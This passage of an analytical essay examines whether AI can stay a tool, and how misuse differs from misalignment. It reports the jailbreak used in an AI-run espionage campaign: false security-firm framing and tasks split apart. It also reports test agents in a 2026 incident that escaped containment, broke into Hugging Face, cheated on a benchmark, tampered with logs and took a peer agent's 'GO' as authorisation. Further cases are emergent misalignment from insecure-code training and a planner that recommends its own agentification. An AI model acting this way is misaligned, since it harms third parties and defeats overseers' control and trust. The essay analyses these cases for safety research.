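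After three weeks the clinic's list is much shorter, but the plan has not led to anyone being treated. Yet no one has altered the planner, which would produce the same ranking from the same data in both arrangements.

The loop meets Kenton and colleagues' definition of an agent, provided that the planner learns from earlier results. If texting had made the list longer, the planner would have learned this from the next week's data and the loop would have done something else. The planner alone is harder to classify. It would rank the actions differently if their effects changed, but it doesn't adjust for what the manager does with the ranking. If she always did the opposite of what it recommended, it would keep putting the same action first. An agent that aimed to shorten the list would learn to put that action last.

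The manager could also produce much the same result without new software, though more slowly, if she came to trust the planner and approved its first choice every Monday without reading the table.

Building such a loop around a language model takes little work. In November 2025, Willison called it the new "hello world" of AI engineering, after the trivial program that beginners write first.

### Why planners might turn into agents

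*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by the independent writer Gwern Branwen, gives two reasons to expect agents to replace tools. The first is economic. As Gwern puts it, people don't want good advice about a route, they want to be at their destination. A person who checks each decision also slows the system down. If checking takes a fraction h of the total time, and engineers make everything else s times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of:

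1 / (h + (1 − h) / s)

Suppose the clinic's planner takes one minute and the manager takes nine, so h is 0.9. Making the planner ten times faster speeds up the whole process by only about 10%. Removing the manager makes the whole process ten times faster.

The clinic's manager may not even improve the decisions. Gwern describes chess competitions in which people played with computers. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to check for blunders. From the late 1990s, players left more of the game to the computer but still contributed a great deal by choosing among the moves it suggested. By about 2007, human mistakes, including clicking on the wrong move, increasingly decided games. But everyone in those competitions agreed that the aim was to win. The manager was useful because she noticed that the planner had the wrong aim, and a better planner with the same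 aim would not have made her less useful.

Gwern's second reason is that agents can become more intelligent than tools. A system that chooses its own experiments can learn more from each one, just as a medical trial can find the best of several treatments sooner if doctors adjust it as results arrive. A system may also learn how long to think about a problem or which parts of its input to focus on. Gwern adds that an agent can always refrain from acting, so if it can learn when to refrain, the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool.

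This argument uses "agent" very broadly. It counts a program that chooses which part of a photograph to examine, even though such a program need not be pursuing any outcome outside the computer. People can also let a system choose experiments without letting it carry them out. Gwern's examples give reason to doubt that a system limited in this way would learn fast enough to compete, but that is an empirical question.

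Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Tools want to become agents* that a planner might recommend being turned into an agent. He points out that anyone who asks a planner how best to use their resources has one unusual resource, the planner itself. For almost any goal, a good plan may therefore be to turn the planner into an agent with that goal. The plan might do this without stating it, by leading people to consult the planner constantly and follow its advice.

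The argument doesn't require the tool to have desires, although the essay's title suggests that it does. If the clinic's planner searched for ways to save staff time, "connect this program to the booking system" might score well for the same reason a human consultant would suggest it. One commenter objected that a tool told to find a plan and stop would do just that. Armstrong replied that stopping afterwards doesn't restrict what the plan contains. A route planner doesn't have this problem because it searches only routes, whereas a general planner's search would include changes to software, including its own, unless its designers found a way to exclude them.

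### Many bounded services

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, questioned whether anyone needs a single general planner. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he describes a future in which people use many AI services, each performing a bounded task with limited time and resources. Together, the services could be as capable as a general agent, because some of them would develop new services. A city that wanted a bridge could use one service to draft designs, another to estimate costs and a third to look for faults, and its engineers would then choose a design.

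Under this arrangement, the service that ranked the clinic's options could read the waiting list but not change it. A separate service could estimate how many patients each option would harm. Keeping the phone line closed would not help either service do its task.

Drexler didn't think this made agents harmless or impossible. In a passage quoted in a comment titled *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*, he writes that the importance of concerns about agents "is assumed, not debated".

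The main difficulty is that someone has to connect the services. Carlsmith describes a company run by programs instead of a chief executive. Each program is bounded, but together they plan how to make money. The boundaries still help, because people can inspect what one service passes to another and use competing services to check each other's work. But the economic pressure Gwern describes applies wherever a person stands between two services.

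Today's software agents combine the two approaches. They use many bounded programs, such as search engines and calculators, but a general-purpose model decides which to use and when. Drexler had hoped to show that people could do without a general system to make those decisions.

### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who helped develop the methods behind modern AI, has proposed a "Scientist AI" that would predict without planning. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue that dangerous agency requires intelligence, goals and "affordances", meaning ways of affecting the world. A Scientist AI would be highly intelligent but have no goals and almost no affordances, since it could only state probabilities.

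They regard a system as goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another. They argue that a program that learns to classify images as accurately as possible has no such preference, but one that gives twice as much weight to one class does. By that standard, a cancer-screening program becomes slightly goal-directed if its developers penalise missed tumours more than false alarms, although nobody would expect it to resist being switched off. The example supports their view that agency comes in degrees, but it also shows that a preference in their sense is not in itself dangerous.

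The design is meant to keep the system from learning goals from its training material or from people's reactions to its answers. Suppose its data include a 1950 tobacco advertisement that calls smoking harmless. A language model trained to continue text would learn to write such sentences. The Scientist AI would instead record that a company made this claim in 1950, and separately estimate the probability that smoking is harmless. The company's wish to sell cigarettes would be one possible explanation of the advertisement. The system would weigh explanations by how simple they are and how well they fit all the data, then use them to estimate the probability of an answer.

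No part of the training would reward the system for what happened after it gave an answer. In *The Case for Scientist AI*, LawZero, the non-profit organisation developing the design, contrasts this with the training of today's assistants. It argues that models trained to please people learn to "care" about the consequences of what they say, which can lead to flattery and to goals nobody intended.

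Bengio and his co-authors also want to use the predictor as a guardrail. Before an agent acts, the predictor would estimate the probability that the action will cause harm, and separate software would block the action if the estimate was too high. The predictor could check its own answers in the same way before anyone saw them.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, offer a mathematical argument that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. By "dangerous" they mean that releasing its answers, even with the guardrail in place, would make a specified harm more likely than some limit allows. They sort all possible predictors into bands according to how far their answers depart from the ideal probabilities. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, and let C be the most that training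 can multiply the share within a band. Then:

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

As an illustration with invented figures, if at most one predictor in a billion is dangerous in any band, and training can multiply that share by at most 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million.

The paper argues that R should be tiny because a predictor that helped to cause a complicated disaster would have to underestimate the danger in a coordinated way across many questions. It argues that C should be small because training does not reward a predictor for the effects of its answers. The result depends on these arguments about how training is likely to behave. If training favoured dangerous predictors by accident, C could be large enough to make the bound useless. The design also needs software to separate claims from facts in an enormous quantity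 of text. The paper states what that software must achieve but does not supply a finished method.

Jobst Heitzig raises a different problem in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026). People act on predictions, which may change whether the predictions come true. In Heitzig's example, a founder asks an AI system how likely her start-up is to succeed, and her investors will read the answer. An answer of 10% would keep investors away and an answer of 90% would attract them, so either answer would become correct once given. Whatever rule the system uses to choose between them therefore affects the company's future.

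The 2025 proposal is to avoid this by asking what would happen if nobody learned the answer. Heitzig objects that the founder will learn the answer, so the prediction would describe a situation that won't occur. The 2026 paper accepts that a choice may remain and assigns it to the surrounding software, which must use explicit criteria that people can audit. Heitzig would remove the choice by having the system report a range.

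In simple cases, Heitzig's method starts with the probability of success if the system gives no information. Suppose that is 30%. Announcing 30% would discourage some investors and lower the chance to 20%, announcing 20% would lower it further, and so on until the figure settled at 10%. The system would then report a range from 10% to 30%. This range leaves out the future in which everyone hears 90% and invests, so Heitzig offers a variant that includes every self-fulfilling answer. The system would not have chosen the founder's future for her, though she might find the resulting range too wide to be very useful.

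The podcast host Rob Wiblin, introducing an interview with Bengio, reports that critics also think the approach would be less technically solid in practice and might arrive too late to matter, because leading models are advancing quickly and are expensive to match. He says that Bengio, responding to the demand for agents, now believes the honest predictor can be turned into a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. The 2026 safety argument doesn't establish this, because it doesn't cover the safety of agents built on top of the predictor.

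### Present-day views of AI as a tool

Other writers hold that AI systems already are tools. In *AI is not an agent*, Margaryan (2025) responds to the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who called AI an agent because it can make decisions and invent ideas by itself. She defines an agent as something that acts with forethought and intention and can regulate and reflect on its own conduct. She argues that machines cannot currently do these things.

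The clinic's loop is not an agent on that definition. But it would delete the same patients whatever anyone called it, so the definition doesn't show that the loop will stay under control. Margaryan also says that AI *should* remain firmly under human control. That is a recommendation about how people use machines, and it would be unnecessary if the nature of machines guaranteed human control.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the recommendation and the prediction separately in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, and think people can keep control of it without drastic measures. They doubt that a system that took instructions so literally that it caused disasters would ever get much power, because it would fail in less important jobs first.

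The clinic example partly supports them. Patients would complain in the first week, and a sensible manager would disconnect the software long before another hospital bought it. This safeguard works less well against faults that appear only when a system has wider permissions, such as those of the code-writing program that Shah and colleagues imagine. It also requires somebody to notice the failures, and the hospital program that underestimated Black patients' needs was widely used before researchers identified the problem.

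*Agents, Tools, and Simulators* treats "agent" and "tool" as different ways of looking at the same system, and adds "simulator" as a third. A simulator reproduces the patterns of something else, as a weather model does. A language model that has only learned to continue text simulates what people write, and since people pursue goals, it often produces text like that of someone pursuing a goal.

In a discussion of the essay, one of its authors compares two chess programs. The first has learned to imitate grandmasters, so it will make a mistake where a grandmaster probably would. The second has learned to win through reinforcement learning, and plays to win from every position. Both look like agents to an opponent. The author suggests that language models begin more like the first program and that later training makes them more like the second.

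This helps explain why people keep arguing about whether such models are tools. The same model can be trained by imitation, act as an agent when given a task, and be a tool of the company that uses it. The essay also notes that users give up detailed control as they delegate more. Someone who builds a spreadsheet chooses every formula, but someone who tells a financial assistant to maximise returns while managing risk lets it decide what that means.

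### What people have built since 2012

Karnofsky made separate claims about whether a general AI system could remain a tool and whether we should expect it to. The first still looks reasonable for many purposes. Route planners still suggest routes without driving the car, and the first version of ChatGPT, released in 2022, could only write replies. Scientists can use a model to suggest an experiment and then decide for themselves whether to run it.

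The "default picture" has been a poor prediction about general systems. By late 2026, companies were building and selling language-model agents that edit files, run programs and work for long periods without a person approving each step. OpenAI's 2026 report on long-horizon models treats such persistence as a source of safety problems the company already has to manage. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says developers build agents because users want them and it makes business sense. It adds that training models to be more effective tends to make them behave more like agents, whether or not anyone intends this.

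Yudkowsky had questioned the prediction at the time by arguing that programs that ask for permission are more noticeable but were never the norm. A car adjusts its fuel mixture without asking the driver, and a trading program buys shares far faster than a person could approve the order.

Karnofsky foresaw how the change might happen, with people giving a tool more freedom to collect data as particular kinds of human review proved unnecessary. Similarly, a programmer who starts by approving each command a software agent proposes may tire of approving harmless ones and let the agent run those automatically. Each step can be reasonable even if nobody would have agreed to the final arrangement at the start.

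His separation between calculating and acting has also partly survived. Developers can still have a person review an action that a language model requests before software carries it out. But the calculation is much less transparent than he hoped. A language model doesn't normally list its options with a score for each, and its explanation of a choice is just more generated text, which may not describe how it made the choice.

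This shows that people who have a useful tool often turn it into an agent, not that tools are impossible. Anyone who thinks only tools are safe therefore also needs a way to stop others from building agents. *LLMs as a planning overhang*, an online essay, raises the concern that excellent planning tools would make agents more dangerous when they arrive. It considers slowing work on tools and speeding up work on agents, so that agents appear before the tools are too powerful. That would bring forward the danger it is meant to reduce, but the concern is fair, since the clinic's loop was only as capable as the planner inside it.

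### What a system without goals would still need

Even if Bengio's design works and produces a system with no goals, the system could still be wrong. The 2026 safety argument does not cover honest mistakes that result from too little data or computing power. If the data contain nothing about a drug's effect on pregnant women, an honest predictor may give a probability of harm that is much too low, and a guardrail that relies on that estimate will let the prescription through. More computing power would not help if the relevant studies don't exist.

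A predictor can be built without deciding which outcomes are good, but somebody also has to give the guardrail a list of harms and a limit on how likely each may be. If the list covers deaths and injuries but not losing one's place in a queue, the guardrail might approve the clinic's text messages. Choosing the list means deciding what people want the system to protect, which is the kind of problem that the owner of Wiener's bottle factory failed to solve. Alignment research on how to specify what people want would therefore be useful, even though the predictor has no motives to correct.

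Honesty also doesn't protect against a malicious user. A predictor that can identify poisonous compounds for a doctor can do so just as accurately for a murderer. Bengio and colleagues give designing biological weapons and writing propaganda to influence an election as examples of misuse. They add that a user could turn the system into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to reach some goal and then carrying out the answers, much as the clinic's software did with its planner.

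Bengio and colleagues propose that the guardrail should refuse questions and answers that carry too much risk. But the guardrail is part of the software around the predictor, so a thief who copied only the predictor could run it without the guardrail. Developers would have to protect the system from theft and decide who may use it without the usual restrictions. Bengio and colleagues accept that technical measures are not enough, and also call for legislation and international treaties.

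## Cases that are both misuse and misalignment

Suppose a murderer steals the predictor and builds a loop around it to poison someone. The murderer is misusing the predictor. But the loop also pursues an outcome that the predictor's developers never wanted, and it may keep doing so after the police arrest him. Several writers think cases like this make the distinction between misuse and misalignment more confusing than helpful.

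### Objections to a sharp split

In the usual scheme Grace describes, a bad outcome counts as misalignment rather than misuse if the AI wanted it and its human makers did not. She tests the scheme on Bob, a businessman considering buying an AI system that plans business strategy. He will struggle without the system, but his company will thrive if he buys it. He suspects that if companies keep buying such systems, the systems will control everything within a few hundred years. He buys one anyway, much as firms run petrol vehicles even when their managers expect climate change to be catastrophic. Eventually the systems, which want only for certain businesses to nominally succeed, devote all the resources in the universe to those businesses.

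Only the systems wanted that future, which suggests misalignment. But it happened only because people like Bob knowingly chose it, which sounds like misuse. For the legislators who left the decision to Bob, it may have been an accident. Grace concludes that outcomes result from the choices of several parties with different values, so it may make no sense to attribute an outcome to just one party's values.

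Her example is a good objection to putting each disaster in a single category, but a weaker objection to the categories themselves. If a drunk driver in a car with worn brakes hits a wall, an investigator can blame both the driver and the brakes, but only if she can tell them apart.

A different complaint concerns responsibility. People often divide existential risks from AI (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future) into misuse and accidents, and count misalignment among the accidents. In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, Krueger (2023) expects most of the danger to come from reckless or negligent use of AI by people who accept some risk to everyone in return for a large personal benefit. He thinks "accident" excuses them, because it suggests nobody could have seen the harm coming, while "misuse" suggests a villain who got exactly the outcome he intended.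 He would rather call most of the risk "structural", like the risk from climate change.

Many readers of his post did not understand the word "accident" this way. One pointed out that the official commission on the "accident" at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant still assigned plenty of blame. Another defended the split but restated it as one between an AI that does bad things its developers intended and an AI that does bad things they didn't intend. On this version, if a man tries to make himself dictator with an AI he can't control, the result counts as an accident, because his wishes make no difference if the AI doesn't carry them out. But someone else in the discussion objected that a side effect people knew about is not an accident, and Bob knew about the side effect in his case.

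Richard Ngo, in his 2024 talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, argues that the distinction between misuse and misalignment matters less as tools become agents. Once a person tells an agent to do something harmful, it can act by itself, unlike a hammer, which someone has to swing. What follows may look the same as if the agent had decided to do it unprompted.

Ngo adds that the technical work overlaps, since monitoring a model for misalignment requires many of the same tools as monitoring its users for misuse. Likewise, a model that behaves well until it sees a chance to do otherwise is hard to distinguish from one in which somebody has planted a hidden trigger. He suggests talking instead about "misaligned coalitions", groups of people and AIs that try to seize power illegitimately. He thinks the people trying to stop such a group usually don't need to know whether humans or AIs are in charge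 of it, but do need to know how powerful it is. For example, keeping models secret may hinder terrorists who want biological weapons, but not a government that has its own models.

### What the distinction is still good for

Ngo's point is strongest for detection. If a software agent is emptying a bank's accounts, the bank should stop it before investigating why it started.

How to prevent the next attack depends on how this one began. If a criminal gave the order, the developer can close his account, and the copies of the model that other customers use are no more dangerous than before. If the agent began the theft by itself during routine bookkeeping, every copy may do the same when given similar work, so the developer has to find out what in the model or its training led to the theft. This difference in remedy is the main reason Shah and colleagues give for separating their areas of risk,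 and it holds even if the areas overlap.

Developers can also use the distinction to define success. When a system does not do what a malicious user wants, protection against misuse has succeeded but alignment with that user has failed.

### How misuse can depend on alignment

*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* treats alignment as a relation among an AI, its users, its developers and society at large. A system can therefore agree with one party while conflicting with the others. An assistant that helps a terrorist is aligned with him but misaligned with nearly everyone else. The same event can then be both misuse, because he used the assistant to harm people, and misalignment, because the assistant acted against his victims.

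Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe a dilemma about future AI agents that surpass people at virtually all mental work. If such an agent had goals its designers did not intend, it would probably seek power, because power helps with almost any goal, and it might end human control of the future. If it were aligned with some group of people, they could use it to dominate the rest. Misuse on that scale seems to require alignment, because an agent with plans of its own couldn't be relied on to carry out a long plan for a dictatorship. The dilemma doesn't arise for a hammer, because a murderer or a carpenter can use it without it sharing their goals.

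They credit the philosopher Simon Friederich with a short argument for the second half of the dilemma. A completely aligned system, by definition, tries to do whatever its operators want, so if they want something terrible, it will try to do that.

They reply that the argument depends on the "alignment target", the group whose goals the system is meant to share. The system gives no weight to the interests of anyone outside that group, so nothing limits how badly it may treat them. Everyone else is therefore at risk if the group contains only one general, but nobody is left outside if it contains every being whose interests count morally. So the meaning of "alignment" does not imply that aligning a powerful system makes misuse likely. A broad target is harder to build than to define, however, because the members of the group want incompatible things, and somebody must decide what the system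 does when they disagree.

Alignment can also be static or dynamic. Suppose that in January the general's system shares his goal of defending the country, and in June he decides to overthrow the government. A statically aligned system keeps its original goal and may get in his way. A dynamically aligned one changes its goals along with his and helps with the coup. This case seems to favour static alignment, but if the general had instead signed a peace treaty in June, the static system might go on fighting.

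Alignment also comes in degrees. A partly aligned system might be safe enough not to seize power but too unreliable to be much use to a tyrant. Another might pose dangers of both misuse and misalignment, if it followed orders just well enough to carry out one catastrophic attack but still pursued aims of its own.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung then consider the methods that developers actually use. In one common method, people compare a model's answers, and further training makes it give more of the kind they prefer. Developers usually want answers that are helpful, honest and harmless. But helpful and honest answers are just as useful to someone planning a poisoning as to a chemist with good intentions. Training for harmlessness works against this, but users keep finding ways around it, and a small amount of further training can remove its effects. The same methods would let a company, or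 a government that controlled the company, replace a model's goals with worse ones, so a model that was first aligned with everybody could end up aligned with whoever last trained it.

They call this conclusion speculative, and it rests on a few techniques in a field that changes quickly. They also think that measures such as independent risk assessments before a model's release and slowing the race between companies reduce the risks of both misuse and misalignment, because neither makes a system more obedient to people who would misuse it.

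### Refusing a purpose and being lied to about it

A system could avoid the dilemma by following most instructions and refusing harmful ones. A hammer can't do this. Some guns have a lock that opens only with the owner's fingerprint, but the lock checks who is holding the gun, not what they intend to do with it. To refuse because of a user's purpose, a system has to distinguish, for example, a request for a poisonous compound from a request for an antidote, and respond to them differently.

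More independence can therefore make misuse harder. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung suggest that a highly capable agent with a stable goal of resisting misuse would usually succeed, while a system with little agency cannot resist on purpose. Making systems less agent-like would then reduce the risk of misalignment but increase the risk of misuse. They add that developers may not build the resistant agent, because customers dislike assistants that refuse them and many safety researchers want AI systems to be "corrigible", meaning that people can correct or redirect them. Someone with bad intentions could also redirect a corrigible system.

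Unlike a hammer, a system that takes account of people's purposes is also vulnerable to lies about them. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying campaign against roughly thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign, with high confidence, to a group backed by the Chinese state. Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002, according to *Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large-scale AI-orchestrated cyberattack*, a client summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss.

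People chose the targets and built a system that used Claude Code, Anthropic's software agent for programmers, to carry out most of the attack. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work, with people making perhaps four to six important decisions in each operation. A small number of the intrusions succeeded. Claude sometimes made things up, claiming to have found secrets that were public.

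Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse work like this. The attackers got round this training by telling Claude that it worked for a legitimate security firm and was testing the firm's defences. They also split the attack into small, innocent-looking tasks and withheld the context that connected them.

The attackers made a false statement about what the work was for, which was useful to them because Claude treats defensive testing differently from theft. The same statement would have made no difference to a password-guessing program. This is a reason to think that "lying to" Claude is more than a figure of speech for finding words that produce the desired output. Claude need not have been conscious, or have felt deceived afterwards, for this to be true.

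The campaign was misuse on nearly any account, and Anthropic treats it as such in its full report. It is less obvious whether Claude was also misaligned. On Christiano's definition, it may have been aligned with the attackers, like the AI that bought apples for someone who preferred oranges. On the approach of Shah and colleagues, Claude made a mistake if nothing available to it revealed the attackers' purpose. But Claude also sorted stolen data by its value as intelligence, an odd task for someone testing a client's defences. If the model had registered this and its training had taught it to carry on regardless, the reason for the harm would have been intrinsic, and the campaign would have been both misuse and misalignment. Anthropic's published account does not settle whether it was both.

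### Training a model on insecure code

Misuse can also produce misalignment. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues further trained language models on about 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a program and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. When they then asked the models about things other than code, some of the answers were alarming, such as the claim that AI should enslave human beings. On eight open-ended questions that the researchers had selected, the retrained version of OpenAI's GPT-4o gave a misaligned answer about 20% of the time, and the original never did. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

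Someone who trained a model this way to plant flaws in other people's software would be misusing it. But he probably wouldn't want it to tell his customers that they should be slaves, so the model would also be misaligned with him.

Training on secure code did not have this effect. Neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it to use in a computer security class. Only the request had changed, so that the assistant was helping a teacher rather than exposing an unsuspecting person to attack. The comparison suggests that the models were learning from the code's purpose, or at least from signs of it, and not just from the code.

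This result does not prove that the models represented a purpose. A model might simply have learned to write flawed code when a request mentions a class, and otherwise changed little. Betley and colleagues showed that such narrow learning is possible. Models they trained to write insecure code only after a trigger phrase gave misaligned answers to other questions only when the phrase was present.

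Later studies found the effect with other material. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced it with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and encouragement to take up dangerous sports. Some of their models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, and even very small models showed the effect. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported a similar effect in models that learned to cheat on programming tasks. When told that cheating was acceptable in this setting, the models still learned to cheat but were much less likely to misbehave elsewhere. This resembles the control with the teacher, because the conduct stayed the same while its apparent meaning changed.

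Researchers disagree about the cause. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* argues that narrow training erodes a model's earlier safety training, so that old tendencies return. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found a pattern of internal activity associated with immoral characters in the model's original training text. Strengthening this pattern made a model's answers worse and weakening it made them better, as though the flawed code had taught the model to play a certain kind of person. The two explanations are compatible, since safety training may work partly by suppressing such characters. Under either explanation, a model can respond to the apparent intention behind an example without having intentions of its own.

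### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. But agents gained internet access and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for answers to the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes these as dangerous actions "that no human directed".

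The test contained 898 tasks, and no OpenAI model had solved 198 of them. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* concludes that difficult or impossible tasks, together with very long working times, led the agents to look for answers increasingly far from where they were supposed to be.

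OpenAI let Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt examine the agents' behaviour at its offices for a total of six days on behalf of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They report their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Greenblatt says in a summary that about 1,200 agents used the message board. The agents found a way to cheat on the whole test within four hours, then worked for days on getting the scoring program to accept it, even trying to tamper with logs. According to OpenAI, this work was unnecessary because its own version of the scorer did not make the check they were guarding against. The investigation was limited to 7 to 13 July at OpenAI's request, although related behaviour had begun in May (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026).

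This wasn't misuse in Google DeepMind's sense, which requires a user who intended harm. OpenAI set the tasks and did not want the attack. By other standards there was plenty of misuse, but the misusers, if there were any, were the agents. They turned a program that OpenAI had provided for installing software into a message board, and they used other people's login details.

Even without malicious intent, the attack need not have been a mistake. A burglar who only wants the money may have no wish to break the window and still know that the house isn't his. In an earlier article, Fortune reported OpenAI's view that the models had no malicious intent and were only trying to solve the test, and quoted a Hugging Face employee, Adrien Carreira, who said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". But OpenAI also quotes an agent's written reasoning, which called the attack "arguably unauthorized"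 and then weighed this against the agent's goal. Other agents read the same message board and declined to take part, one of them because what it saw was "clearly unethical". Such reasoning may not reveal how a model reached its decision, but it shows that the relevant information was available to the models.

One agent is harder to classify. It hesitated to act against a real company until another agent posted "GO", which it took for authorisation. It was wrong about who could give permission, just as Claude was wrong about who employed it. But OpenAI found that its agents did not consistently distrust goals they received from each other. That tendency belonged to the models, so by the standard of Shah and colleagues the reason for the agent's action was at least partly intrinsic.

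People at OpenAI made mistakes. A team noticed the message board and some forbidden internet access in late May. In late June, staff traced suspicious activity to one of the tests and advised that there was no need to stop it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or did not act on. Krueger's worry about the word "accident" applies here, because the word would make these failures sound like bad luck. "Structural risk" would not be much better if it means harm that no single party could have prevented. OpenAI was monitoring its models' written reasoning in much of its other work, but not in these tests. It says that its late-August monitoring system, which it had improved with hindsight, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the intrusion.

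Misalignment fits best, though the definitions reach it by different routes:

- For Shah and colleagues, the harm had intrinsic reasons that the developer did not endorse. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded cheating and probing for weaknesses, and that both had become more common as training went on.
- Dung's definition gives the same verdict, since what the training rewarded differed from what the designers wanted.
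- Carlsmith's applies if the agents planned their actions in pursuit of a faulty objective, as several days of coordinated work suggest.
- Ngo and Bales would have to identify an undesirable goal. Passing a test is harmless, but passing it at any cost to other people is not.
- Christiano's definition is the hardest to apply. OpenAI had asked the agents to pass the test, and they were trying to. But it wanted to learn what they could do honestly, and an agent that tampers with logs is not trying to help anyone learn that.
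- Baum's measure depends on which situations count. In later experiments, OpenAI found that attacks on infrastructure could become more than a hundred times rarer when the model ran with the instructions and software that customers get.

OpenAI calls the behaviour misaligned and, CyberScoop reports, concluded that it was as much a failure of alignment as of security. Better containment might have kept the same models from reaching Hugging Face, whatever their aims.

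The two companies' responses support the case for keeping misuse and misalignment apart. Anthropic closed the spies' accounts, warned their targets and worked with the authorities. OpenAI had no attacker to ban. It quarantined the model, delayed some training runs and said it was expanding the training that rewards models for stopping safely when a task is impossible. But both companies also put more effort into monitoring, as Ngo would expect, and Hugging Face, the victim of OpenAI's agents, could tell little from the attack about whether it was misuse or misalignment. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, four days before OpenAI linked it to OpenAI's own agents.

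### Agents as misusers

People who work on computer security have started to speak of misuse by machines. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit known for its lists of common security problems, has "Tool Misuse and Exploitation" as the second entry in its list for software agents. Microsoft's overview of the list says the entry covers the misuse of legitimate tools through unsafe combinations or ambiguous instructions, among other causes. The *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide*, published by the security company Palo Alto Networks, attributes the misuse to the agents themselves: "Agents misuse legitimate tools".

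Saying that an agent misused a tool may be only convenient shorthand. An engineer who finds that a company's email program has sent out confidential files wants to know which component gave the order, and "the agent misused it" identifies that component. The entry also covers cases in which an attacker manipulates the agent. In those cases, we could say that the attacker misused the email program through the agent, as the technician misused chisels through the robot.

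But sometimes no person has told the agent to act as it does. No one at OpenAI thought of using the installation program as a message board, and no outsider suggested it. The agents also found a new way to do it after OpenAI's repairs wiped out the first board, so they behaved quite differently from the script that kept calling the weather service. If use is a kind of goal-directed action, as Scheele's account implies, what the agents did is a good candidate for use by a machine, and it was contrary to the program's purpose.

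The agent that deletes backups to free disk space is a smaller case of the same thing. It misuses the backup program, and on several definitions it does so because it is misaligned with its user. "Misuse" then describes how the agent treated the program, and "misalignment" describes its relation to the user. Blame is a separate question, which depends on what the people who built, tested and supervised the agent could have known.
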